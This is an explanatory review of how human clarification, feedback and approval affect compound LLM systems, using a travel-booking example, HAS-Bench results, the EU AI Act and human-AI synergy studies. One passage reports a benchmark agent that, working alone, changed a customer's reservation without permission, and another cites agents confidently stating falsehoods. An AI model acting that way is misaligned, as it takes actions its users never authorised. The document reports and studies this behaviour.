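# Human feedback in compound LLM systems: when it helps and when it degrades performance

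## What is a compound LLM system, and where can a person act in it?

A compound LLM system is a computer system that uses several interacting parts to do a task, at least one of them a large language model (LLM). An LLM is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it takes in text and produces text in reply. The other parts, or components, may be further calls to a language model, a search engine, a database, ordinary code, or a checker that tests a result before anyone relies on it. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is a compound system, and so is a coding assistant that writes a program, runs it and fixes what fails. Many of these systems contain an agent, which is an LLM that plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the name "compound AI system" to a post by the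 Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research group. Its definition excludes a model that has only been trained further, because that training refines the model without connecting it to other components.

People can act in a compound LLM system at many points, and what their input can change depends on where it enters. They may supply information that a request left out, judge a draft, approve a payment, or provide examples that engineers later use to train the models. A human in the loop is a person whose input is used while the system runs or while engineers improve it.

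### The system as a graph

Researchers usually draw a compound system as a directed graph: a set of points, or nodes, joined by arrows, or edges. Each node is a component, and each edge carries the output of one component to another as text or data. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, write the work of a single node as

Y = f(X; Θ)

where X is everything that arrives along the incoming edges, f is the operation (a model call, a search, a calculation), Θ stands for the node's settings and Y is what it sends on. Some settings are numbers, such as the weights inside a language model. Others are text, such as the prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for the model. Edges can switch on and off depending on the query and on what has happened so far, so the same system may take a short route for an easy request and a long one for a hard request.

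One small compound system is self-refine, which *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example. A generator drafts an answer, a critic comments on it, and a refiner rewrites the answer. All three are language models, but a human reviewer could do the critic's job. Many experiments on "feedback" use an AI critic like this, with no person involved.

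The example from here on is an assistant that books travel. The user's request goes to a planner, an LLM that turns it into dates, airports and limits. The planner sends these to a search tool and builds an itinerary from the flights and fares that the tool returns. A checker compares the itinerary with the request and either sends it back to the planner or passes it to a booking tool, which reserves the seats and pays. That last edge leads out of the system, to an airline and a bank card, where a mistake costs money.

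Dent (2026), in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, describes one such product, which can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. In November 2026, four companies, including Travelport and Mastercard, announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight in a live transaction, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). The transaction was a demonstration, and the companies gave no date for a public service.

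### Clarification, feedback and control

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for people and agents working together, represents the person as another node in the graph, with their own edges and permissions. It distinguishes clarification, which acts on the input, from feedback, which acts on the output, and control, which acts on the action. Either the person or an agent can start the exchange, and a designer can vary how much authority the person has.

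Suppose a user types, "Get me from Denver to New York for Thursday's meeting, within company policy." *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026), part of a series presented by the consultancy Cognizant, observes that a similar request leaves open whose policy applies and which restrictions govern the booking. The planner therefore asks whether to follow the employer's policy or the client's. The user answers that the client is paying and allows economy only. In this step, called clarification, the user supplies missing information before the search begins.

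The assistant then shows an itinerary with a four-hour stop in Chicago. The user replies that the stop is too long and that they would pay up to $80 more for a nonstop flight, and the planner searches again. The reply is feedback because the user is judging something the system has already produced.

The user can exercise control when the booking tool stops before payment and shows the flight, the date and the $412 price. The user can then approve, refuse, change the booking, or close the assistant and buy the ticket themselves. The November demonstration worked similarly. FinWave Japan reports that the user approved the exact booking and amount before payment, and that a Mastercard mechanism tied this approval to the transaction. If the transaction did not match the approval, the payment would not go through, and any later purchase needed the cardholder's approval again.

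The same words can be clarification, feedback or control, depending on when the person says them. "Not Newark" is clarification when it answers a question about airports, feedback when it responds to a proposed itinerary, and control when it stops a payment. In the first case, the system has not yet acted on the wrong assumption. In the second, it has searched and made a plan, and in the third, it has done everything except charge the card.

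Wu and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a rebooking task, in which a customer wants the cheapest economy flights on the following day. Running alone, the agent asked no questions, kept the original business cabin and changed the reservation without permission. When it could consult a partner, it asked for the cabin and flights, presented a candidate, obtained authorisation and got the booking right. A third run, with more input from the partner, also succeeded but took 50% more turns than the second. The partner was GPT-4.1 playing the customer, so the example shows how the scheme can work but is not evidence about real travellers. The example is also not typical of the simulation, since over all 31 airline tasks an agent running on GPT-4.1 fully completed 16.1% alone and only 9.7% with the simulated partner, although its average partial credit rose from 46.4% to 56.9%.

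### When people act, and in what form

People can act before, during or after a run, a division that Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in their survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*. Before the run, they set goals and limits, such as when the employer loads its travel policy and the traveller states a budget. During the run, they answer questions, correct drafts and approve payments, which lets the system adapt at once but requires somebody to be available and attentive. Afterwards, they can rate or comment on the trip, which interrupts nobody but comes too late for that trip.

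The input also takes different forms, and each leaves something for the system or its developers to guess.

| Form | In the travel example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Two stars out of five | Whether the price, the route or the timing was at fault |
| Preference pair | Of two itineraries for one request, the user marks the second as better | Why it is better, and whether either is good |
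| Edit | The user swaps the 6 a.m. flight for one at 9 a.m. | Whether the change should apply to other trips |
| Written comment | "The stop in Chicago is too long" | Which component should change, and how |
| Approval | The user presses "pay" | Whether the user read the details |
| Silent behaviour | The user keeps the booking, or cancels it | Whether the flight was bad or the meeting moved |

Zou and colleagues note that ratings and comparisons are easy to collect but give a less specific signal. Edits give the system more information but take the user more effort. A user can also judge the whole trip or a single leg of it, and judging a single leg is more useful for finding a fault.

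A person's input can affect a single run or persist across runs. When the user complains about Chicago, the complaint becomes part of X, the planner's input for this run. It is gone when the run ends, and the planner is unchanged for the next traveller. To affect later runs, the complaint has to change something that persists. A developer can rewrite the planner's prompt, which is the textual part of Θ, or train the model, which changes its weights, the numerical part. The system can also store the complaint in a memory and add it to X in the next run. Zou and colleagues mention AdaPlanner, which stores successful plans as skills to reuse, and PRELUDE, which infers a user's preferences from the user's edits to its text. Persistence also carries a risk, since a traveller who accepted economy because a client was paying may then be booked in economy on every later trip.

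Training on human feedback is the most thorough way to make input last. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which output people would choose, and scores each output. Engineers then adjust the original model until its outputs score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. People never see most of the outputs from this last stage. The reward model scores them instead, so errors in its predictions carry over into the training.

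### Why several components make human input harder to use

With a single model, people judge the output of the same model that engineers train. In a compound system, they judge the combined result of several components, which engineers may train separately. The traveller sees the booked trip but not the planner's list of dates or the fares that the search tool returned, so her two-star rating covers the joint work of four components. Working out which of them caused the bad result is the problem of credit assignment.

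Seeing the intermediate steps would not be enough for a user to judge each component. In *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of an intermediate output depends on how the other components use it, so nobody can rank two such outputs in isolation. In their example, GPT-4 writes captions for the image generator DALL·E, and a user asks for three pictures of a cat growing progressively angrier. GPT-4 wrote captions of rising anger and DALL·E drew each one accurately, yet one of the two sets they show had no clear progression. A different pair, Llama-3-8B and Stable Diffusion XL, got only 32% of similar tasks right. A user could fairly reject the failed set, but the rejection would not identify a component that had done its own job badly.

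Errors also spread from one component to the next. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common case in which a model misinterprets the query, the search returns irrelevant material, and later tool calls use that material. If the travel planner picks the wrong Thursday, the search tool will return real fares, the itinerary will be valid and the payment will succeed, but the trip will be booked for the wrong week.

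Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced such paths through 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it. An LLM annotated the runs, and people have not yet checked its work, although it placed the error's start within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs. No people took part in the runs. The LLM judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 runs and was the most direct remedy in none, but it based this on logs, and nobody has rerun the systems with a reviewer in place. The timing matters most for people who see only the end of a run,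 because by then the error has passed through a median of five recorded steps.

A correct final answer can also hide errors, because one agent may adopt a false statement and a later one repair it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each question with and without a planted error and compared what every agent received and produced. From these local measurements they predicted how strongly errors would disturb the final output, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. They also used the measurements to choose which agent should receive extra retrieved evidence, and accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without retrieval. The help came from documents rather than people, but it had to go to a particular agent, and the final answer alone would not have shown which one.

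A person's contribution can also get lost as it passes through the system. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a four-stage pipeline on mathematics problems. In the first, each stage received only the message from the stage before it; in the second, each stage also received the original problem. The model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems in the first version and 55.5% in the second. The wording of a single instruction also had a large effect. In a shorter pipeline, instructing one stage to list the numerical quantities lowered the same model's accuracy by 36.5 points. Adding a request to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss to 7.0 points.

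Nobody intervened in those runs, but a person's clarification can be lost in the same way. Suppose the traveller explains that she uses a wheelchair and needs a long connection, and the planner passes on only "Denver to New York, Thursday, economy". A checker that sees only that will accept a 40-minute connection. Reminding the planner would probably do little. Bu and colleagues tested pipelines in which the loss occurred between two later stages. On all seven models they tried, showing the original problem to the stage after the loss worked better than showing it to the stage before. On one of the two benchmarks, reminding the earlier stage was slightly worse than giving no reminder.

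Correcting a faulty component can make the whole system worse. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a customer-service pipeline of four LLM modules: a query rewriter, a planner, a router that picks the tool, and a reply writer. They replaced each module's output in turn with a correct one, reran the rest, and found that the router contributed most to failure. They then added five worked corrections to the router's prompt, each with an input, the wrong output and the right one, and the failure score rose on two of three models. On all three models, adding such corrections to the prompt of the query rewriter, two steps earlier, gave better results than adding them to the router's, and the difference was statistically significant on two.

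Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had come to compensate for the router's habitual mistakes, so correcting the router made the whole system perform worse. This is still a hypothesis. The evidence comes from three models on one retail benchmark, and another LLM supplied the corrections. The harm also seems specific to pasting past corrections into the router's prompt, since rewriting its instructions or giving it a stronger model changed almost nothing. Still, pasting in corrections is an obvious way for a developer to reuse travellers' edits.

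Designers of methods for tuning whole systems know that improving one component can harm another. Chen and colleagues, in their analysis of which model to use for each component, assume that this never happens but concede that it sometimes does. The Optimas method of Wu and colleagues gives each component a local score, meant to predict how much its output helps the final result. A change to one component can make the other scores unreliable, because earlier components now feed a different successor and later ones receive different inputs from those used to set their scores. The method therefore updates the scores with new comparisons as the system changes, and it keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a small set of test cases. For a traveller's edit, that would mean rerunning complete bookings, from request to ticket, before adding the edit to the planner's prompt.

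## Why keep a person in the loop?

Asking a person takes time, and even a well-meant correction can make a compound system worse, so a designer needs a reason to ask. There are four reasons, which discussions of oversight often fail to distinguish. The person may know something the system cannot find out. Their taste or values may define what counts as success. They may catch errors that the system misses. Or somebody may have to authorise the result and answer for it. Each reason can apply without the others. For example, a traveller who knows nothing about air fares still has to tell a booking system whether she minds leaving at 6 a.m.

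### What each reason depends on

The need for information is the strongest reason to keep a person in the loop when only that person knows a fact the system needs. On the trip to New York, only the user knew that the client was paying. This reason holds only if the person knows the answer and no easier source, such as a calendar or a company database, can supply it. The answer must also reach the component that needs it, and the pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested often lost such details between stages.

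Whether a nonstop flight is worth another $80 depends only on what the traveller wants. A system might guess correctly from her past bookings, but the guess would still have to be judged against her wishes. A system that keeps a person in the loop for this reason must consult the person whose wishes count. A travel manager who approves a colleague's itinerary may be the wrong person to ask about early starts.

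For catching errors, simple arithmetic decides whether a reviewer is worth having. Let e be the share of runs that the system gets wrong alone. Let r be the recovery rate, the share of those failures that the reviewer turns into successes, and d the disruption rate, the share of good runs that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer then changes the success rate by

e·r − (1 − e)·d

and helps only if the result is above zero, before anyone counts the cost of the reviewer's time.

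Authority is a different reason to keep a person in the loop, because the person who has it need not know more or judge better than the system. A cardholder may refuse a payment for a bad reason or no reason. A person with authority needs real power to stop the action, enough time and information to use that power, and a law, contract or employer that holds her or somebody else responsible afterwards. If a booking tool charges the card while the cardholder is still reading, she has no authority over the payment, whatever the screen shows.

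### What better models change

Suppose a reviewer fixes half of an assistant's bad bookings and spoils 2% of its good ones. If the assistant gets 20 bookings in 100 wrong, the reviewer fixes 10 and spoils 1.6, so review clearly helps. If a better model gets only two wrong, the same reviewer fixes one and spoils about two, so review adds errors overall. Review breaks even when the assistant's error rate is about 4%.

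The reviewer may also get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight has become harder as systems have advanced. Reviewers of older systems checked a single prediction or risk score, whereas an agent's user faces plans, tool calls and messages between components, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. They also cite Bainbridge's (1983) irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. If they are right, r falls along with e. Their paper is a position paper, though, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own work, so it does not establish how fast r falls.

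Better models weaken the other three reasons less. A planner cannot deduce who is paying for a trip if nobody has written it down, however skilled it is, so e stays high on such tasks. Access to information matters more than skill here, and a planner that can read the user's email will need to ask less often. Models may learn to predict taste, but the traveller still decides whether the prediction was right, and she can change her mind. Authority hardly depends on accuracy. The cardholder has the same right to refuse a $412 charge whether the assistant errs once in ten bookings or once in ten thousand.

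### HAS-Bench and the five levels of authority

That argument still needs testing. HAS-Bench, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, provides some relevant measurements by running the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. Its 397 tasks cover six domains: retail (94), telecom (100) and airline (31) customer service, coding (115), research (30) and bargaining (27). The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-3.1-8B, all models from 2024 or 2025. Each agent normally tried each task once per setting.

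The benchmark grades human authority on a five-level scale, but the experiments fully cover only two levels and partly cover a third.

| Level | Division of work | Coverage in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | The agent works alone | Five models, six domains |
| A2, minimal human input | The agent asks only at key points | None |
| A3, equal partnership | Agent and person go back and forth | Five models, six domains |
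| A4, agent-assisted | The person leads and the agent helps | GPT-4.1 only, in coding and research |
| A5, human-driven | The person works throughout, with the agent on call | None |

Wu and colleagues left out A2 because it is close to A1, and A5 because it reduces the agent to an assistant. Leaving out A2 matters for anyone building a product, because an agent that works alone and stops for approval before paying, as in the November flight demonstration, is closer to A2 than to any of the tested levels.

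The three runs of the airline rebooking task show how the levels differ. The customer's opening request does not mention economy, and at A1 the agent is not allowed to ask questions and is set to assume approval. Working alone, it therefore keeps the business cabin and changes the reservation without permission.

At A3, the agent involves the customer for three of the reasons. She supplies missing information when she answers the question about the cabin and flights, she can catch an error when she looks at the candidate booking, and she gives the agent authority to proceed with her final yes.

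At A4, the agent also asks which airport she prefers, checks the price and the dates separately, and requests permission even to read the reservation. The extra questions lengthen the run without changing the booking. Under the benchmark's scoring rules, a request for permission to read something counts as over-asking and scores zero. This run is only an illustration, since the experiments at A4 included no airline tasks.

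### Where participation helped and where it hurt

Averaged over the five models and six domains, moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of fully completed tasks by 8.4 percentage points and the task score, which gives partial credit, by 11.5. The largest gains came with GPT-4.1 on 30 research tasks, where equal partnership recovered 65.4% of the tasks that had failed under autonomy and raised the task score by 36.7 points. The model completed four of the 30 tasks alone and 20 with a partner.

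Success rose in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and domain, did not change in nine and fell in four. Readers can calculate the number of tasks behind each change from the published percentages. The table gives the four declines, followed by two research results for comparison.

| Model and domain | Tasks | Solved at A1 | Solved at A3 | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
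| DeepSeek-V3, airline | 31 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, telecom | 100 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retail | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, research | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the last row, DeepSeek-V3 solved six research tasks alone and six different ones with a partner. Comparing the averages would show no effect from the partner.

Across all six domains, GPT-4.1 with a partner solved 73 of the 307 tasks it had failed alone and failed 22 of the 90 it had solved alone. Both rates are about 24%, so the net gain of 51 tasks came from having many more failures than successes to begin with. At the same rates, a model that solved half the tasks alone would gain nothing. The rates might well differ for such a model, and with one run per task, some of the changes must be chance. Still, a large average gain on a benchmark that the agent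 mostly fails is weak evidence that a partner would help an agent that mostly succeeds.

Among these five models, the more capable ones did not gain less from human input. GPT-4.1 improved by 16.9 points in full completion, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest, fell by 0.2. This may not count against the claim that better models need people less, because 221 of the 397 tasks depend mainly on a fact or requirement that the agent has not been told. On such tasks, a stronger model benefits because it can use the answer. Llama had plenty of human input on the coding tasks, where its partner took 41% of the steps, but it produced something to evaluate in only 36% of them. On the research tasks, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a proposal but hardly consulted its partner, and none of its proposals passed.

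Wu and colleagues also tested which kind of input helped with which kind of task. Using GPT-4.1, they allowed the partner only clarification, only feedback, only control, or all three. The rows below give the percentage of failed tasks that each arrangement recovered, except the last row, which gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

| Why the task needs a person | Clarification | Feedback | Control | All three |
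|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person holds a fact | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Requirements exist but nobody stated them | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people's wishes need reconciling | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| The work needs checking in rounds | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| The goal changes midway | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |
| An action needs authorisation | 51 | 54 | 100 | 97 |

The results broadly support treating the four reasons separately. Questions worked best for missing facts and unstated requirements, feedback for checking work, and control for authorisation. In five of the six rows, the best single kind of input beat all three together, though some gaps are small and the row on changing goals covers at most 18 tasks. Control alone recovered a third of the tasks that lacked a fact, possibly because a refusal carries some information or because some failed runs succeed on a second attempt.

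Raising authority from A3 to A4 helped more in coding than in research. Full completion on the research tasks rose from 13% at A1 to 67% at A3, but only to 70% at A4. In coding, completion rose from 39% to 52% and then 64%, so returns diminished only in research. Across both domains, A4 solved 27 tasks that A3 had failed, but it also failed 13 that A3 had solved. In research, those counts were eight and seven. An LLM judge attributed seven of the 13 losses to input that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input, and found no case of misleading advice.

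In these runs, the simulated user volunteered one prepared message at a fixed turn, and the agent had instructions to give such messages high priority. The 13 losses are therefore evidence about unprompted, scheduled advice. This is narrower than human leadership, because a person in charge could watch the work and choose when to speak.

### What simulated people leave untested

No real person collaborated in any of these runs. GPT-4.1 simulated the human in the main experiments and also judged outcomes written in natural language. In the research runs behind the two record figures, it was the agent as well. Wu and colleagues checked whether the choice of simulator mattered by running GPT-4.1 as the agent on 60 tasks with four models as the user. It completed 15% of the tasks alone and between 27% and 40% with a simulated user. The gain was smallest when GPT-4.1 was also the user, so the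 main results do not seem to depend on using the same model in both roles.

Four human reviewers examined a sample of 79 scenarios, and 91% passed their checks for realism and usability. Their review covered the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the simulated users behave like people. A simulated user has the relevant facts in its instructions and answers when the agent asks. Real customers forget details, misread questions, answer a different question or stop replying. The runs also don't measure whether a real reviewer would notice a plausible mistake after checking dozens of bookings that day.

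Task selection is another limitation of HAS-Bench, because LLM reviewers checked during construction that each scenario depended meaningfully on human participation. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents use a person who has something to contribute, but provides little evidence of how often ordinary work needs one. Experiments with real people are needed to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

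### A legal duty to provide oversight

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary travel assistant would probably fall into neither group. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

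The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work.

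None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

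From those dates, the law will be reason enough for a company covered by Article 14 to provide for oversight, regardless of experimental results. But the law is not evidence that oversight improves results. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to show that the system makes fewer mistakes with an overseer than without one, though the word "effectively" may allow regulators to ask for such evidence.

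In HAS-Bench's authorisation tasks, an agent could have a high safety rate and still score poorly on the task. When control was the only human input, the agent never took a protected action without approval, so its safety rate was 100%. But its average task score was 38.6%, the lowest of the seven combinations of input that Wu and colleagues tried, compared with 47.4% when all three kinds were available. The safety rate also measures only whether approval came before the action, so a partner who approved every request without reading it would produce the same 100%.

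### Should collaboration come before autonomy?

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy. They say that autonomous agents confidently state falsehoods and act on vague instructions without clarifying them. When an agent does harm, it is also unclear whether the developer, the deployer or somebody else is responsible. A person in the loop could correct the falsehoods, clarify the instructions and take responsibility. Zou and colleagues would measure progress by how well a system works with people rather than by how autonomous it is.

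The researchers concede that people's feedback varies with personality and circumstance, that simulated users often fail to reproduce that variety, and that evaluations tend to ignore the work that collaboration demands of people. Several of them went on to build HAS-Bench, whose results support part of their case by showing that agents benefited from asking about what they had not been told. The case for having people correct false statements is more likely to weaken as models improve, and it also needs evidence that real reviewers notice the false statements.

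Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that current agents give overseers too little help. A user must pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, foreseeing side effects and approving a stream of requests, until approval fatigue makes her stop reading closely. The paper notes that governance frameworks list what an overseer must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can do it at each decision. A rule that only requires a person in the loop can therefore give false assurance, because everyone else assumes that person is checking.

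They would keep the person in the loop, but they want developers to add pauses at strategic points and interfaces that help overseers understand again what the agent is doing. They also want companies that deploy agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and help them maintain their professional skills. Zou and colleagues also call for better monitoring and for measures of human workload, so the two sides agree on much of the remedy.

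They differ more over accountability. Zou and colleagues argue that a human supervisor makes responsibility clearer, because the law can often treat that person as the responsible party. Mitchell and colleagues object that oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. If the planner picks the wrong Thursday and the traveller presses "pay" without noticing, she ends up with a ticket for the wrong week and the company has a record that she approved it.

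## Do people and AI together do better than AI alone?

HAS-Bench compared an agent working alone with the same agent plus a simulated partner. Experiments with real people usually measure how well people do a task without AI and then with it, and many never measure the AI alone. This matters because the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on whether it is compared with people alone or AI alone.

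### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's prediction and then made the final decision were right 69% of the time.

In this experiment, people with AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Augmentation is the gain over the person alone, so it was 14 points. Synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone, which here was the AI, so it was −4 points.

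Which figure matters depends on the available options. A travel site that was free to act on the AI's verdicts would make fewer mistakes without the reviewers and would save their wages. Where a law or an employer requires a person to decide, using the AI alone is not an option, and the 14 points are the relevant figure. A vendor who reports only augmentation may be leaving out the best-performing option, the AI alone.

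The same researchers also had people classify pictures of birds, using the same kind of interface. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, a synergy of 9 percentage points.

### What the pooled experiments show

The 2024 meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments into an average. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and mostly used AI that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported a successor that covers only generative AI. AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates automatically as new studies appear.

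Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. A positive value here means the combination of people and AI did better.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
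| Augmentation (against the person alone) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Synergy (against the better of the two alone) | −0.23 | −0.35, from only 171 results |

A g of 0.53 puts the average person with AI above about 70% of people working without it, if scores follow a bell curve. This is a substantial benefit, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement suggests the pattern is not limited to older AI.

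The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure. It comes from 54 experiments, against 451 for augmentation, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the synergy figure shrank from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remained statistically significant. The measure is also slightly biased against synergy because it compares the person and AI together with whichever scored higher alone in that experiment. When the two are about equally good, that baseline is a little too high.

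### When combinations do better or worse

In the 2024 data, relative ability made the largest difference. Synergy was +0.46 when people alone were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Augmentation was large (0.74) when the AI was better, and AutoAnalysis again found more augmentation where the AI was stronger. A company that measures only augmentation will tend to get its best results on tasks where its staff are lowering the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

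The synergy figure for 2024 also varied by type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, although the creation figure rests on 34 results and could be zero. Relative ability may again partly explain the difference, because in AutoAnalysis the AI alone clearly outperformed people on decisions, while the two were about equal at creation.

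AutoAnalysis also found more augmentation and more synergy when people and AI divided the labour, with each handling different parts of the task. For synergy the p-value was 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if division of labour had no effect. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to draw a firm conclusion. In the travel assistant, dividing the labour would mean that the traveller decides how much a nonstop flight is worth and the search tool finds the fares. Having her check every fare would duplicate the tool's work.

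None of these comparisons shows cause and effect. For example, experiments that divide the labour may also use better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory because they tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Results also vary widely, and about 93% of the variation in both outcomes reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling noise, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular product.

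AutoAnalysis is further limited to peer-reviewed papers in English, and because review and publication take time, the models in them are older than those now in use. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, so 0.53 may be too high. The pipeline can also make mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

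For compound systems, a more serious gap is that these studies mostly cover one kind of human input. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone. The evidence is therefore mainly about people who judge an output, and it is of little use for cases where a person supplies missing information, such as a traveller who tells the planner that the client is paying. Without that fact the planner might have no way to succeed, which would make this the kind of task the analysis left out.

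### How a combination falls below its better member

A person who always accepts the AI's answer will score the same as the AI alone. A person working with the AI does better than the AI alone only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce by changing its right answers.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a formal theory of synergy. It sorts cases into eight patterns, according to whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone if and only if the AI is wrong more often than right when the person overrules it.

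The accuracy figures imply that wrong overrides outnumbered right ones by four in every 100 hotel reviews. With the birds, right overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 17 in every 100 pictures. The AI got only 27 in every 100 pictures wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27.

The earlier formula for a reviewer's effect also shows how selective a person has to be. With error rate e, recovery rate r and disruption rate d, the person helps only if

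r / d > (1 − e) / e

If an AI is right 73% of the time, a person reviewing its answers must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, or the review will lower accuracy. The required ratio rises to 9 when the AI is 90% accurate and 49 when it is 98% accurate.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, with CORA. In this compound system, an LLM searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if not, and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own.

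Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, an augmentation of 11.8 points. Chanda and colleagues do not report synergy, but their published counts are enough to calculate it.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

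CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so synergy was −4.9 points. The physicians correctly departed from its answer 31 times and wrongly departed from it 67 times. In 61 of those 67 cases, they started with a wrong answer and still gave a wrong one after seeing CORA's correct answer. They fixed 34% of CORA's errors and spoiled 10% of its correct answers, so they were about three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. Because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, they needed to be seven times as likely to match its accuracy alone.

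The physicians were right in 48 decisions where CORA was wrong, and CORA was right in 171 where the physicians were wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the first kind of case "opportunity" and the second "risk". Someone who always knew whether to believe the physicians or CORA would have scored 94.0%, well above CORA alone.

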